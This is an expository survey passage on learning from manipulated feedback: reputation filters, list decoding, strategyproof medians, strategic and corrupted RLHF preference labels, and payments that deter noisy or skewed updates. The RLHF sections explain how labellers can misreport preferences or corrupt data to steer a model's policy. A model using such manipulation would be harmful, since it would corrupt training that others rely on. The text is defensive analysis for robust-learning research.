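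Awerbuch and Kleinberg prove that the average regret per honest user falls to any chosen small constant in polylogarithmic time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Earlier methods took linear time. If the power were three, increasing the size from a thousand to a million would double the logarithm and make the new method take eight times as long, while a linear method would take a thousand times as long.

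Christiano objects in his dissertation that equal expected quality is a strong assumption, and that resources that behave adversarially are likely to violate it. For example, a restaurant could cook well for diners with many followers and badly for everyone else. His own bounds don't need the assumption. They are weaker than Awerbuch and Kleinberg's, but he shows that nobody can achieve the stronger bounds without statistical assumptions.

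### A filter that serves every group

Sometimes the newcomer has only to accept or refuse an offer. She passes the Lantern and wonders whether to go in. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, designed a protocol for such decisions. H now contains the 20 vegetarians and the restaurants that are good for them. Its benchmark, OPT(H), is the payoff that the vegetarians would have had by accepting every offer from those restaurants and refusing all the others. The protocol guarantees an expected payoff of at least

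OPT(H) − O(ρ·(N·T²)^(1/3))

for every H, where T is the number of offers, N counts diners and restaurants together, and payoffs lie between −ρ and ρ.

A central planner keeps a table P with the probability that each diner should accept each restaurant. Every entry starts at 1. After each round, the planner predicts two further tables, J for "join" and C for "cut", and changes each entry of P to

P + J·(1 − P) − C·P

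If an entry is 0.6, a join of 0.25 raises it to 0.7, and a cut of 0.25 lowers it to 0.45. The planner chooses J and C with an online learning algorithm, which does nearly as well over time as the best fixed pair of tables from a large class.

For every possible H, this class contains a pair that joins the members of H to one another and cuts them off from everyone else. If some H had earned much less than its benchmark, applying that pair in each round would have raised the total payoff considerably. But the algorithm guarantees that no pair in the class would have done much better than the changes it made, so no H can have fallen far short of its benchmark. To avoid examining every set separately, the algorithm uses a single matrix whose entries describe how likely two users are to belong together.

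The same protocol covers dealings between people. Suppose Alice can do Bob a favour that lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3 half the time and by nothing otherwise. If Bob reports getting nothing, an outsider can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice didn't do the favour, or Bob is lying. Let half the users be honest, and let k be the number of rounds per user. If the honest users knew who the others were, each would gain 0.25k on average. The protocol guarantees about 6k^(2/3) less than this, ignoring constant factors, so it ensures a net gain only after about 14,000 rounds per user. When a fifth of the users are honest, it takes about 3.4 million rounds.

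Christiano proves that a loss of order ρ√(NT) is unavoidable, and thinks a better protocol could probably match this bound. In the favours example with half the users honest, such a protocol would reduce the 14,000 rounds to about 600. The number of users doesn't affect these figures as long as the honest share stays the same. A later version of the paper, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), claims near-optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user.

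The protocol filters offers but doesn't look for the best one. If the newcomer would otherwise eat well at home, she has to set the zero point of her payoffs herself so that a mediocre dinner at the Lantern counts as negative. The protocol also handles one interaction at a time, and Christiano describes it as far from practical.

### Critics who choose their readers

Now suppose that M critics predict before each dinner whether a particular diner will enjoy it. Afterwards she can mark every critic right or wrong, including those she ignored, and post the marks on a public board. This is a shared version of *prediction with expert advice*, a standard problem in which a learner tries to do nearly as well as the best of several advisers.

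If the newcomer knew who the vegetarians were, she could follow the critic who had served them best. Since she doesn't, a program could make a copy of each critic for every possible set of users, have each copy advise only its own set, and treat the copies as separate critics. With 100 users, this would require about 10³⁰ copies of each critic. Christiano's 2016 algorithm avoids this by letting each critic learn whom to advise.

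1. Each critic has a weight. For each diner it also has a number z between 0 and 1, initially 1/2, for how strongly it advises that diner.
2. Before a dinner, the program chooses a critic with probability proportional to weight times z.
3. After the dinner, critics gain weight if they did better than the program's average choice and lose weight if they did worse. The lower a critic's z for that diner, the less its weight changes.
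4. Each critic also raises its z for that diner if it did better than the program, and lowers it if it did worse.

When the newcomer asks, a critic with a weight of 0.02 and a z of 0.9 for her counts for 0.018. A more popular critic with a weight of 0.10 and a z of 0.1 counts for only 0.010, so a critic whom most people ignore can still guide the vegetarians. If a paid reviewer keeps marking the vegetarians' best critic wrong, that critic's z for the reviewer falls towards zero, and his marks then barely affect the critic's weight.

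The proof uses the best critic for H, which could increase its weight by advising only the members of H. Because this critic learns whom to advise, it does nearly as well as if it had advised only them from the start. The weights always add up to one, so no critic can keep beating the program in the rounds when it gives advice. The best critic for H therefore can't have beaten the program by much in the rounds that involve H. For this simple version, the total regret of H after T rounds with N users is at most of order √(T·(log M + N)).

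A refined version does better for small groups. One of its changes addresses a less obvious way for critics to lose weight. Suppose the vegetarians' critic also advises people for whom it is no better or worse than the program, and each success or failure changes its weight by 10%. One success and one failure multiply the weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the critic slowly loses weight. Christiano therefore adds a small penalty that keeps critics from advising people they neither help nor harm.

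If a fraction α of the users belong to H, with α below one half, and everyone makes k decisions, the main part of the average regret per member is of order

√(k·((log M)/|H| + log(1/α)))

where |H| is the number of members. Someone learning alone would have regret of order √(k·log M), and members who knew one another would have √(k·(log M)/|H|). The term log(1/α) is the cost of not knowing who belongs to the group. It can't be avoided in general. If the town consists of 1/α equal groups, a newcomer who is told exactly who belongs to each one still has to find out which group is hers.

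Christiano's notation leaves out a further term, of order √(T·log log T) for the whole group. This term is the same for a group of any size, so each member's share of it is larger in a small group. The table gives the resulting number of extra wrong predictions per member over 100 dinners, with 100 users, 1,000 critics and all constant factors ignored. A diner who learned alone would make about 26.

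| Members of H | If they knew one another | Main term | Further term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 33.9 | 149 |

The 20 vegetarians do somewhat better than they would alone, with about 21 extra mistakes each. A group of five gets a worse guarantee than its members could achieve separately. The guarantee depends on the number of people in the group as well as their share of the total. If 500 people out of 10,000 (also 5%) have the same tastes, the further term falls to about 3 and the total to about 21.

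Most people's tastes match only roughly. Suppose the 20 vegetarians are really four groups of five, and each group's own best critic is right 5 percentage points more often for its members than the best critic for all 20. Over 100 dinners, the shared critic makes 5 more mistakes for each person, so the guarantee for the 20 is about 26 extra mistakes, against 51 for the groups of five. Over 10,000 dinners, the shared critic makes 500 more mistakes, and the guarantees are about 720 for the 20 and 530 for the groups of five. Both guarantees hold throughout, so nobody has to decide when to switch from one to the other.

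In his dissertation, Christiano shows how the program can also use information about which users are friends. Without this information, manipulators add regret of order √(kβ) per honest user, where β is the manipulators' share of all users. Using the friendship network changes β to the share of honest users' links that lead to manipulators. If 30% of users are manipulators but only 2% of honest users' friends are, the bound falls to about a quarter of its earlier value. The dissertation also extends the method to contextual bandits, where a diner learns only about the option she chose.

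### A short list instead of one answer

These methods need many rounds of feedback, but sometimes a learner has only one large batch of reports. If fewer than half of them are honest, she can't be sure of any single answer, but she may be able to produce a short list that contains the right one.

List decoding comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. According to *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020), Elias and Wozencraft proposed in the 1950s that when a signal is badly corrupted, the decoder should list every message that could have produced it. Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought the idea to machine learning in 2008 and applied it to clustering. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed it for data of which only a fraction α is real. They call a problem *(m, ε) list-decodably solvable* if an efficient algorithm can return at most m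 answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth.

Suppose 1,000 people have each scored all 100 restaurants in a town, and 200 of them share the newcomer's tastes, so α = 0.2. She wants those 200 people's average score for each restaurant, to predict how much she would like it. The other 800 may give any scores. If they form four groups of 200, each as consistent as the real one, the newcomer sees five equally plausible sets of averages. When these sets are far apart, a list needs five entries to be sure of containing the right one.

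A list of five answers can also be enough. Charikar and colleagues prove that the list needs at most 1/((1 − s)α) entries, where the learner chooses s between 0 and 1/2. With α = 0.2, setting s to 0.1 gives at most five answers. Setting it to 0.5 gives at most ten, but the bound on the error is about 2.2 times smaller.

For estimating averages, the error of the best answer on the list is at most of order

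σ·√(log(2/α)/α)

where σ² limits the variance of the honest reports in any direction. For α = 0.2 this is about 3.4σ, ignoring constant factors, and it doesn't grow with the number of restaurants. By comparison, the scores of one like-minded reviewer would typically be about 10σ from the average over 100 restaurants. The theorem requires at least 100/α = 500 reviewers here, and if at least 51% of the reports are real, a single answer is enough.

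The algorithm gives each report its own estimate and keeps all the estimates inside a small ellipse. False reports that resemble the honest ones can't move the estimates far. False reports that differ greatly stretch the ellipse, so the algorithm can identify them as outliers and remove them. It then sorts the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the process within each cluster, and returns one answer per cluster.

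The newcomer can use her own dinners to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of log m trusted observations to be enough to choose among m candidates. Suppose the right candidate correctly predicts whether she will enjoy a dinner 80% of the time, and each wrong one does so half the time. She eats at a variety of restaurants and keeps the candidate with the most correct predictions. By a standard probability bound, 42 dinners give her at least a 95% chance of choosing correctly among five candidates, and 50 are enough for ten. She then has a guide to all 100 restaurants. By the estimate in the first section, she might need 66 visits to rule out a single inferior restaurant without the list.

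The reverse is also possible. If three trusted reports are enough to solve a problem, a learner with none can pick three reviewers at random, work out an answer from their reports, and repeat this about (1/0.2)³ = 125 times. At least one trio is then likely to consist entirely of people like her, but she has 125 answers to choose from.

### A false group

Suppose the owner of the Lantern knows how this works. He hires 200 people to give 99 other restaurants the same scores as the newcomer's group. Her group gives the Lantern 0.3 on average, and the hired reviewers give it 0.9.

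A list-decoding algorithm may merge the two groups, which puts the Lantern at 0.6. If σ is 0.1, the guarantee allows an error of about 0.34 over all the restaurants together, and the merged answer is off by only 0.3. The guarantee holds, but the whole error falls on the one restaurant the owner cares about. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that when a false cluster lies very close to a real one, an algorithm must either combine them or risk splitting the real one. If the algorithm does separate the groups, the newcomer's dinners at the other 99 restaurants can't help her choose between them, so she has to try the Lantern.

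The online methods instead limit the damage by bounding the regret of H, even when outsiders imitate H for as long as they like. With the filter, each additional dishonest user adds at most order ρk^(2/3) to the honest users' total loss over the first k interactions per user, so the added loss per interaction shrinks over time. But a false reviewer can do this harm without first having been useful, which the influence limiter prevents. Christiano accepts weaker limits on the damage from each fake identity because his protocol also works when users rarely get advice from the same person twice.

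If accounts are cheap, the owner can hire 20,000 reviewers instead of 200. The vegetarians' share then falls and their guarantee becomes worthless, so the filter depends on verified identities. Christiano suggests that newcomers could pay a deposit to cover the harm they might do, and get it back if all goes well.

The bound also handles rare disasters poorly. If a dinner normally has a payoff between −1 and 1 but a poisoned one has a payoff of −1,000, ρ becomes 1,000 and the bound grows a thousandfold. Christiano would like a bound in which the loss from such events depends only on the number of users, not on the number of interactions, but he leaves this open.

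### A learner whose tastes nobody shares

Suppose the newcomer is the only vegetarian in town. Among 1,000 reviewers her share is 0.001, so the list could have 1,000 entries, and the theorem's guarantee would apply only with at least 100,000 reviewers. With 100 diners and 100 restaurants, the filter's guarantee would be useless to her until she had received about two million offers. In the critics' problem, the bound in the last row of the table is more than 180 extra mistakes in 100 dinners.

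She can protect herself by also running an ordinary learning algorithm on her own experience. She treats this algorithm and the shared program as two critics and learns which to follow. Choosing between two critics adds about √(100 × log 2) ≈ 8 mistakes over 100 dinners, so she makes at most about 35 instead of 26, again ignoring constant factors. The same precaution would help the group of five. It is harder to apply when she sees only the result of the option she chose, because she has to use some dinners to test each method.

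The precaution also protects her if she wrongly believes that others share her tastes, and she can keep posting honest marks while she uses it. However, each extra user raises the filter's bound on total regret by the same amount, so her presence adds as much to the bound for everyone else as a manipulator's would. Only users who share a group's tastes help its members spread that increase.

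## Informants who shade their reports to move the result

A cook makes one pot of curry for three regulars and asks each how hot it should be. They would like 2, 5 and 9. If the cook uses the mean, honest answers give 5.3. The regular who likes 9 can get it by answering 20, since (2 + 5 + 20)/3 = 9. The regular who likes 2 can then answer −19, which brings the mean down to 2. The counter-gradient attack works the same way.

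If the cook uses the median, honest answers give 5 and nobody gains by lying. The regular who likes 9 gets 5 with any answer above 5, and a lower answer could only move the median further from 9. The regular who likes 5 already has what she wants. A rule is *strategyproof* if no informant can get a result he prefers by lying, whatever the others report. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) credit Moulin (1980) with proving that the median of single numbers is strategyproof, even against groups who coordinate their lies.

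With an even number of informants, the usual convention of averaging the two middle answers can let an informant gain by misreporting. If two regulars want 0 and 1, the curry comes out at 0.5, but the regular who wants 0 can bring it down to 0 by answering −1. Moulin's remedy is to add an imaginary regular whose answer the cook fixes in advance.

Strategyproofness limits what a liar can gain and Byzantine robustness limits the harm he can do, and a rule can have either property without the other. If the cook always follows the same regular, nobody has a reason to lie, but a hostile regular in that position could spoil every pot. With a trimmed mean, the cook drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. One liar can't push the result outside the range of the honest answers, but he can still gain by lying. Suppose five regulars want 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9. Honest answers give 5, but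 if the regular who wants 6 answers 10, the cook averages 4, 5 and 9 and gets 6. Byzantine guarantees usually need an honest majority, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues suppose that every informant would like to bias the result.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical test for strategyproofness. The other informants' reports must fix the menu of results an informant can get, and the rule must give her her favourite from that menu. Suppose two regulars answer 2 and 5, and a third truthfully says 9. Under the median, she can get any result from 2 to 5, and she gets 5, the best available to her. Under the mean, she could get 9 by exaggerating, but her truthful answer gets her 5.3, so the mean fails the test. The test assumes that the cook commits to a rule before hearing the answers, which the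 receiver in cheap talk cannot do.

### Reports with more than one number

The geometric median is the point that minimises the total distance to the reports. Each report pulls on it with equal strength, and it lies where the pulls cancel. With three reports, the pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, and an informant can exploit this.

Suppose the cook now asks how hot and how sour the curry should be. Ada wants (0, 0). Carl wants (0, 3.46). Ben wants so much heat that he always pulls straight along the heat scale. If all three are honest, the geometric median is (1, 1.73), which is 2.00 away from what Carl wants. If Carl exaggerates and asks for (0, 5.20), the result moves to (1.5, 2.60), which is 1.73 away from what he actually wants, closer by a factor of about 1.15.

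In other cases the gain can be much larger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule *α-strategyproof* if lying never reduces an informant's distance from his target by more than a factor of 1 + α. They prove that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α. In their proof, the other reports lie almost on a line, as they would if many regulars disagreed widely about heat and hardly at all about sourness. If the result moves a little in heat, the other reports still pull in nearly the same directions, but if it moves in sourness, they all pull it back towards the line. An extra informant can therefore shift the heat much more easily than the sourness, and if he wants to change both, he does better to report a point closer to the line than his target. If everyone does this, the reports move even closer to a line and the incentive to lie grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that voters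 could end up ignoring every issue except the most polarised one, although an informant can gain a lot only if his target is in a very precise place.

With many informants, the property partly holds again. If they report independently, and each report contains at least five numbers drawn from a smooth distribution, the largest possible gain depends on how unevenly the total distance curves around the result. If Λ is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least, the proven limit on α lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1. This limit is zero when opinion is equally spread in every direction. It lies between 0.25 and 3 at Λ = 4, and is at least 4 at Λ = 100. The guarantee is therefore weak for polarised groups. The researchers also propose rescaling the polarised dimensions before taking the median, but nobody yet has a general method for finding the right scale.

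The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof when informants care about the distance between the result and their target. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 1984 result of Kim and Roush that, in two dimensions, it and its generalisations are the only strategyproof rules that are continuous and treat all informants alike. Unlike the median of single numbers, it can be manipulated by informants who coordinate their reports. In the earlier example, the truthful reports (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a coordinate-wise median of (0, 0, 0), which is a distance of 1 from each informant's target. If all three agree to report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the result is 0.82 from each target.

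### Strategic preference labels

Language model developers face this problem when people label which of two answers is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the developer fits a reward function to the labels and then trains the model's *policy*, its way of choosing answers, to earn a high reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who want to influence that policy.

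In their model, d known features describe each answer, and k labellers each compare n pairs. Labeller i's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with private weights θᵢ. She prefers answer A to answer B with probability

e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

where r is her reward. A strategic labeller labels as if she had other weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest *social welfare*, the average reward over all labellers.

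Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that existing methods give labellers a reason to lie. One of these methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare, in effect adds up the labellers' estimated rewards. Suppose answer A has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer B has (3/4, 0), and the first labeller has weights (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). If both label honestly, the totals are 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so the method chooses A, which is worth 1/2 to the first labeller. If she instead labels as if her weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike the feature the second labeller likes, the totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B. The method then chooses B, which is worth 3/4 to her.

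One labeller can also ruin the result for everybody else. Suppose ten of eleven labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of her shop, with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.9999 for accuracy and doesn't mention the shop. Answer B rhymes almost perfectly, which nobody cares about, and its only value is a faint mention of the shop, worth 0.01 to her. If she labels as if she cared only about rhyme, with a weight of 1, B's reported total just exceeds A's, and true total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01.

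This attack works because the other labellers' preferences are ten times weaker than the strongest preferences the method accepts. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would stop this attack but not the simpler lie. In that case, scaling would turn (1, −1) into (0.71, −0.71), and B would still win 0.53 to 0.50.

### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited labels. With 50 labellers, that is 2%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which concerns voting rules that choose one winner from the voters' rankings. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking, one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

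1. Take an election with k voters and m candidates, where m is at least four. Turn each voter into a labeller and each candidate into a possible answer to a single prompt. Give every answer a feature of its own, so that labellers can value the answers in any way.
2. Let each labeller's reward be 1 for the answer she ranks first, 1 − δ for the second, and δ(m − j) for the answer in any later place j, where δ is tiny. The rewards are in the same order as her ranking.
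3. Declare the candidate whose answer the RLHF method chooses to be the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule, and the theorem leaves only two possibilities: either there is a dictator, or at most two candidates can ever win.
4. Suppose there is a dictator, who ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method chooses A, for a total reward of 1. B would have given k − δ, so the method achieves about 1/k of the best welfare.
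5. Suppose instead that only two candidates can win. If all the voters share a ranking that puts these two in third and fourth place, the method chooses an answer worth almost nothing, when another was worth k.

Choosing answers at random doesn't avoid the limit. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof randomised rule must be a lottery over dictators and rules confined to a fixed pair of answers. Suppose every labeller has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. A dictator never picks that second choice, and with enough possible answers the fixed pairs hardly ever include it. The lottery therefore nearly always produces an answer worth about 1 instead of k.

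If no reward is negative, picking one labeller at random and using the policy she wants reaches the limit. Each labeller has a 1 in k chance of being picked, and if picked she does at least as well as under the best compromise. But the proof of the limit assumes that labellers may rank the answers in any order and place almost no value on all but two of them. A method can do better if the developer knows that preferences and policies have more structure.

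### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that uses such structure.

1. For each labeller, estimate the weights that make her labels most likely.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, which contains her reported weights with high probability.
3. Take the coordinate-wise median of the labellers' weights, for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
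4. Score each policy by the worst of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The method assumes that the average feature values policies can produce form a box (the *hyperrectangle assumption*), so the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. If the weights are known exactly, the best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Each labeller in effect casts a yes-or-no vote on every feature. Exaggerating doesn't make her vote count for more, and voting against her own preference can only hurt her.

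In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and an error may turn a labeller's weak yes into a no. She might prevent this by exaggerating. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most she can gain by misreporting is

κᵢ·√(d/n)

and the welfare that the method loses is at most

√(d/k) + k·κ\*·√(d/n)

where κᵢ and κ\* are small when the labelled pairs cover the relevant features well. For κ\* the pairs need to cover only the best policy. For κᵢ they must cover every policy, since a liar might steer the system towards any of them.

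The welfare bound requires far more data than the incentive bound. With ten features, 100 labellers and both coverage terms equal to 1, about 1,000 labels per labeller reduce the possible gain from lying to 0.1, but reducing the second welfare term to 0.1 takes ten million per labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove only that a loss of order √(d/n) is unavoidable, so the extra factor of k may come from their method or their analysis.

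The term √(d/k) also depends on a lemma that the median of many labellers' weights approaches their average, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. Suppose 70% of labellers slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% like it very much, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.23 but the median is −0.1, so the method suppresses the feature however many labellers the developer hires. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore needs a symmetry condition that the lemma doesn't state.

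### How realistic is the box?

The hyperrectangle assumption fails whenever one feature can be increased only by reducing another. Suppose an answer can be brief or thorough but not both. One labeller gives brevity a weight of 0.6 and thoroughness a weight of 0.5. The other two labellers' weights, in the same order, are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.9). The medians are 0.4 for brevity and 0.5 for thoroughness, so the method makes the answer thorough. If the first labeller, who prefers brevity, falsely reports a weight of 0 for thoroughness, the median for thoroughness falls to 0.1 and she gets a brief answer. Without the hyperrectangle assumption, labellers can manipulate the median even when the developer knows every reported weight exactly.

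Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the shape that replaces the box when a deployed model chooses between two answers to each query. If αz is the difference between the two answers' features for query z, the possible average outcomes are

{ E[tz·αz] : −1/2 ≤ tz ≤ 1/2 }

where tz is how strongly the model favours one answer, and the average runs over the queries it will receive. This shape is a *zonotope*, a sum of line segments. It is a box aligned with the features only if the two answers to each query differ in a single feature. Real answers usually differ in several at once, so the assumption is a poor description of a language model.

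However, the model can set each tz separately, so the choices form a box even when the features don't. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to design a strategyproof rule under which people vote on each query. They also show that a single model can match the average effect of such a set of choices on everyone, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. But voting again doesn't account for how strongly people feel. They also assume that the developer already knows what everyone reports wanting and which queries will arrive, so their analysis doesn't cover the estimation errors that account for most of Kleine Buening and colleagues' bounds.

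### Corrupted labels instead of strategic ones

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) makes no assumption about why labels are false. It allows a fraction ε of the labelled pairs to be corrupt, whether an attacker flipped labels or altered the descriptions of what people compared, or people made mistakes. The learner estimates a reward function with a confidence region and chooses a policy that does well under the worst reward in that region.

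*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several agents who act together but have different goals, such as cars at a junction. Each of the m data points contains two recorded runs and a label for each agent showing which run it prefers. The attacker sees all the data and may change up to a fraction ε < 1/2 of the points. The aim is to find a joint policy close to equilibrium, as measured by the *Nash gap*, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

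If the clean data cover every direction in the space of features, the gap is of order nε, where n is the number of agents and ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupt. This leaves out a slightly worse exponent and a term of order n/√m, which shrinks as the amount of data, m, grows. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways one agent could depart from it, the gap is of order n√ε. With 1% of the data corrupt, the factor multiplying n rises from 0.01 to 0.1. More data don't remove either error. Both methods need an impractical amount of computation, so Nika and colleagues give a faster one, which finds a weaker kind of equilibrium with the same √ε error.

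The corruption model and the strategic model protect against different dangers. If 100 labellers contribute equally to a dataset, one of them can corrupt at most 1% of it, and the corruption bounds limit the harm whatever that labeller wants. But if all 100 shade their labels a little, more than half the data may be false, and the bounds no longer apply. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is designed for that case. Its welfare bound assumes that each labeller either tells the truth or follows a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, so it doesn't cover saboteurs. Their definition of strategyproofness also doesn't rule out gains from collusion.

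Nika and colleagues count corruption by data point, and every data point includes a label from every agent. A single agent who changes his labels on more than half the points therefore takes the whole dataset outside their guarantee, even if a hundred other agents are honest.

### Paying for honest updates

None of the methods so far uses money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several ways to pay for honest feedback. One adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, in which each participant pays for the loss that her report causes the others. In the example with answers A and B, one labeller gained 1/4 by lying and made the other labeller lose 1/2. Under VCG she would pay 1/2 for the lie, which is more than she gained, and nothing if she told the truth.

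The survey also covers *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to firms that want accurate models for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals.

In the simplest case that Dorner and colleagues study, N firms want to estimate the same average. Each sends its own sample mean to a server, which returns the mean of all the messages. A firm's reward is its rivals' average squared error minus λ times its own squared error. A firm can add random noise to its message and then subtract the noise's effect from the server's mean, so sabotage doesn't make its own estimate worse. The paper proves that there is no equilibrium in which every firm's distortion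 is finite, because adding more noise always hurts rivals more as long as they give the server's mean any weight.

They therefore charge each firm C·‖mᵢ − m̄‖², where mᵢ is its message and m̄ the mean of all the messages, and divide each firm's charge equally among its rivals. If a firm adds noise of variance α², its rivals' average squared error rises by at most α²/N². Its own expected payment, after subtracting what it receives from its rivals' charges, rises by

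C·α²·((N − 1)² − 1)/N²

so honesty is an equilibrium when C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1). For ten firms the threshold is 1/80. With C = 0.02 and noise of variance 100, a firm would gain at most 1 from its rivals' errors and pay 1.6. With only two firms no charge works, because both are equally far from the mean and the payments cancel.

When all the firms are honest, their expected payments are zero, and their errors are of the same order as under full cooperation. This is better than the Byzantine results, where adding participants doesn't remove the error from a fixed share of liars. The improvement comes from assuming that firms respond to charges. There are also dishonest equilibria, which Dorner and colleagues consider hard to coordinate on. However, they cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which people paid by peer prediction ended up using dishonest strategies.

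If firms can't exchange money, the server can punish suspicious messages by returning a noisier estimate. The theorem requires every firm to give the shared estimate some minimum weight, because a firm that relied entirely on its own data would not care about the server's noise and could send unlimited noise itself. Earlier versions of the paper claimed the result under weaker conditions. The researchers found the mistake when they used a language model to help translate their results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

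Dorner and colleagues also prove a version for training over many rounds, in which the designer can make the noise a rational firm adds as small as they like by setting the charges high enough. They tested this on handwriting recognition and on judging the sentiment of tweets, with a third of the clients adding noise. Without charges, these clients gained by adding noise, but with high enough charges they did best by adding almost none. The tweet task needed higher charges because noise did more damage there. Both the theorem and the tests cover only random noise, not updates that push the model in a chosen direction.

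Firms may also want to pull the shared model towards their own data. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, consider agents on a network without a server, who can add noise to their gradients and multiply them by a factor a of at least 1. In one example, N agents estimate an average. If one agent multiplies its gradients by a, its distance from its own preferred value eventually falls to N/(a + N − 1) of what it would otherwise be. With ten agents and a = 11, the distance is halved.

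Under their mechanism, neighbours pay one another directly. After each round, both compute how abruptly each one's model has changed course:

‖θₜ₊₁ − 2θₜ + θₜ₋₁‖²

where θₜ is the model's parameters in round t. The agent with the larger figure pays the other Cₜ times the difference. If one agent's single parameter goes from 5.0 to 4.6 to 4.3, its figure is 0.01. If its neighbour's goes from 5.0 to 4.6 to 3.2, the figure is 1.00, and the neighbour pays 0.99·Cₜ. Both have seen all six numbers, so neither can misstate the bill. Chen and Wang prove that for convex problems the agents still reach the best shared model, and that an agent's total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training continues. But this guarantee says only that honesty is nearly the best policy when everyone else is honest, which is weaker than strategyproofness.

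### What the designer must know and charge

For a single average, the designer needs to know only the number of firms to find the threshold for C, provided that the firms all value money on the same scale as accuracy. A firm that cares too little about its own accuracy may refuse to join. With ten firms, participation is guaranteed only if λ is above about 0.12.

Repeated training requires the designer to know more. To set Cₜ, Chen and Wang's designer needs an upper limit on how strongly any agent's reward depends on the model, as well as limits on how fast gradients change and how well connected the network is. How strongly a firm's reward depends on the model is private business information, and firms that want low charges have a reason to understate it. Someone also has to enforce the payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider payments often impractical.

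Honest firms with unusual data also pay charges based on distance from the average. Dorner and colleagues' expected payment of zero is an average over the data a firm might have had, so a firm that knows its customers are unusual can expect to pay every time, and a higher C makes this worse. In the handwriting test, though, 90% of honest clients paid less than 0.006 on average, much less than the loss that heavy noise would have caused.

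Finally, charges deter only agents who mind paying. Chen and Wang exclude saboteurs, and note that a saboteur that always sent tiny gradients might even collect payments from its honest neighbours.

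## Agents who misreport the quality of their own action

A restaurant that describes itself on a booking site is both an informant and one of the learner's options. The same is true of a contractor who bids for a job or an AI service that bills for its own work. Each wants the learner to choose it and, unlike a third party who recommends an action, also controls what she gets afterwards.

Such an agent can misdescribe its features before the learner chooses, as when a restaurant lists dishes it doesn't serve. It can also put in less effort than it could, or withhold part of what its work produced. A false description changes her choice but not the quality of the dinner. Low effort and withheld value both make the dinner worse, and she often can't tell which happened.

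### Caterers who keep part of the value

Suppose the newcomer orders lunch for her office every day from one of three caterers. For the price she pays, they could provide lunches worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on average, but she doesn't know these figures. A caterer can use cheaper ingredients and keep the difference. Braverman, Mao and colleagues describe this as a bandit problem in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (2017). Each time the learner picks an arm, it privately receives a reward v between 0 and 1, passes x on to the learner, and keeps v − x.

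An algorithm with low regret can still leave her without a good lunch, because regret only compares what she got with what the caterers actually served. If all three serve worthless lunches, her regret is zero.

The caterers have a reason to serve almost nothing. If they compete, the best one has to serve lunches worth slightly more than 0.7 and keeps about 0.2 a day, but if all three serve almost nothing and split the business equally, it keeps 0.3. The table shows long-run daily averages, and its last column is for a mechanism described below.

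| | Competing | Sharing the business | Second-price mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer worth 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Caterer worth 0.7 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Caterer worth 0.4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Learner | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

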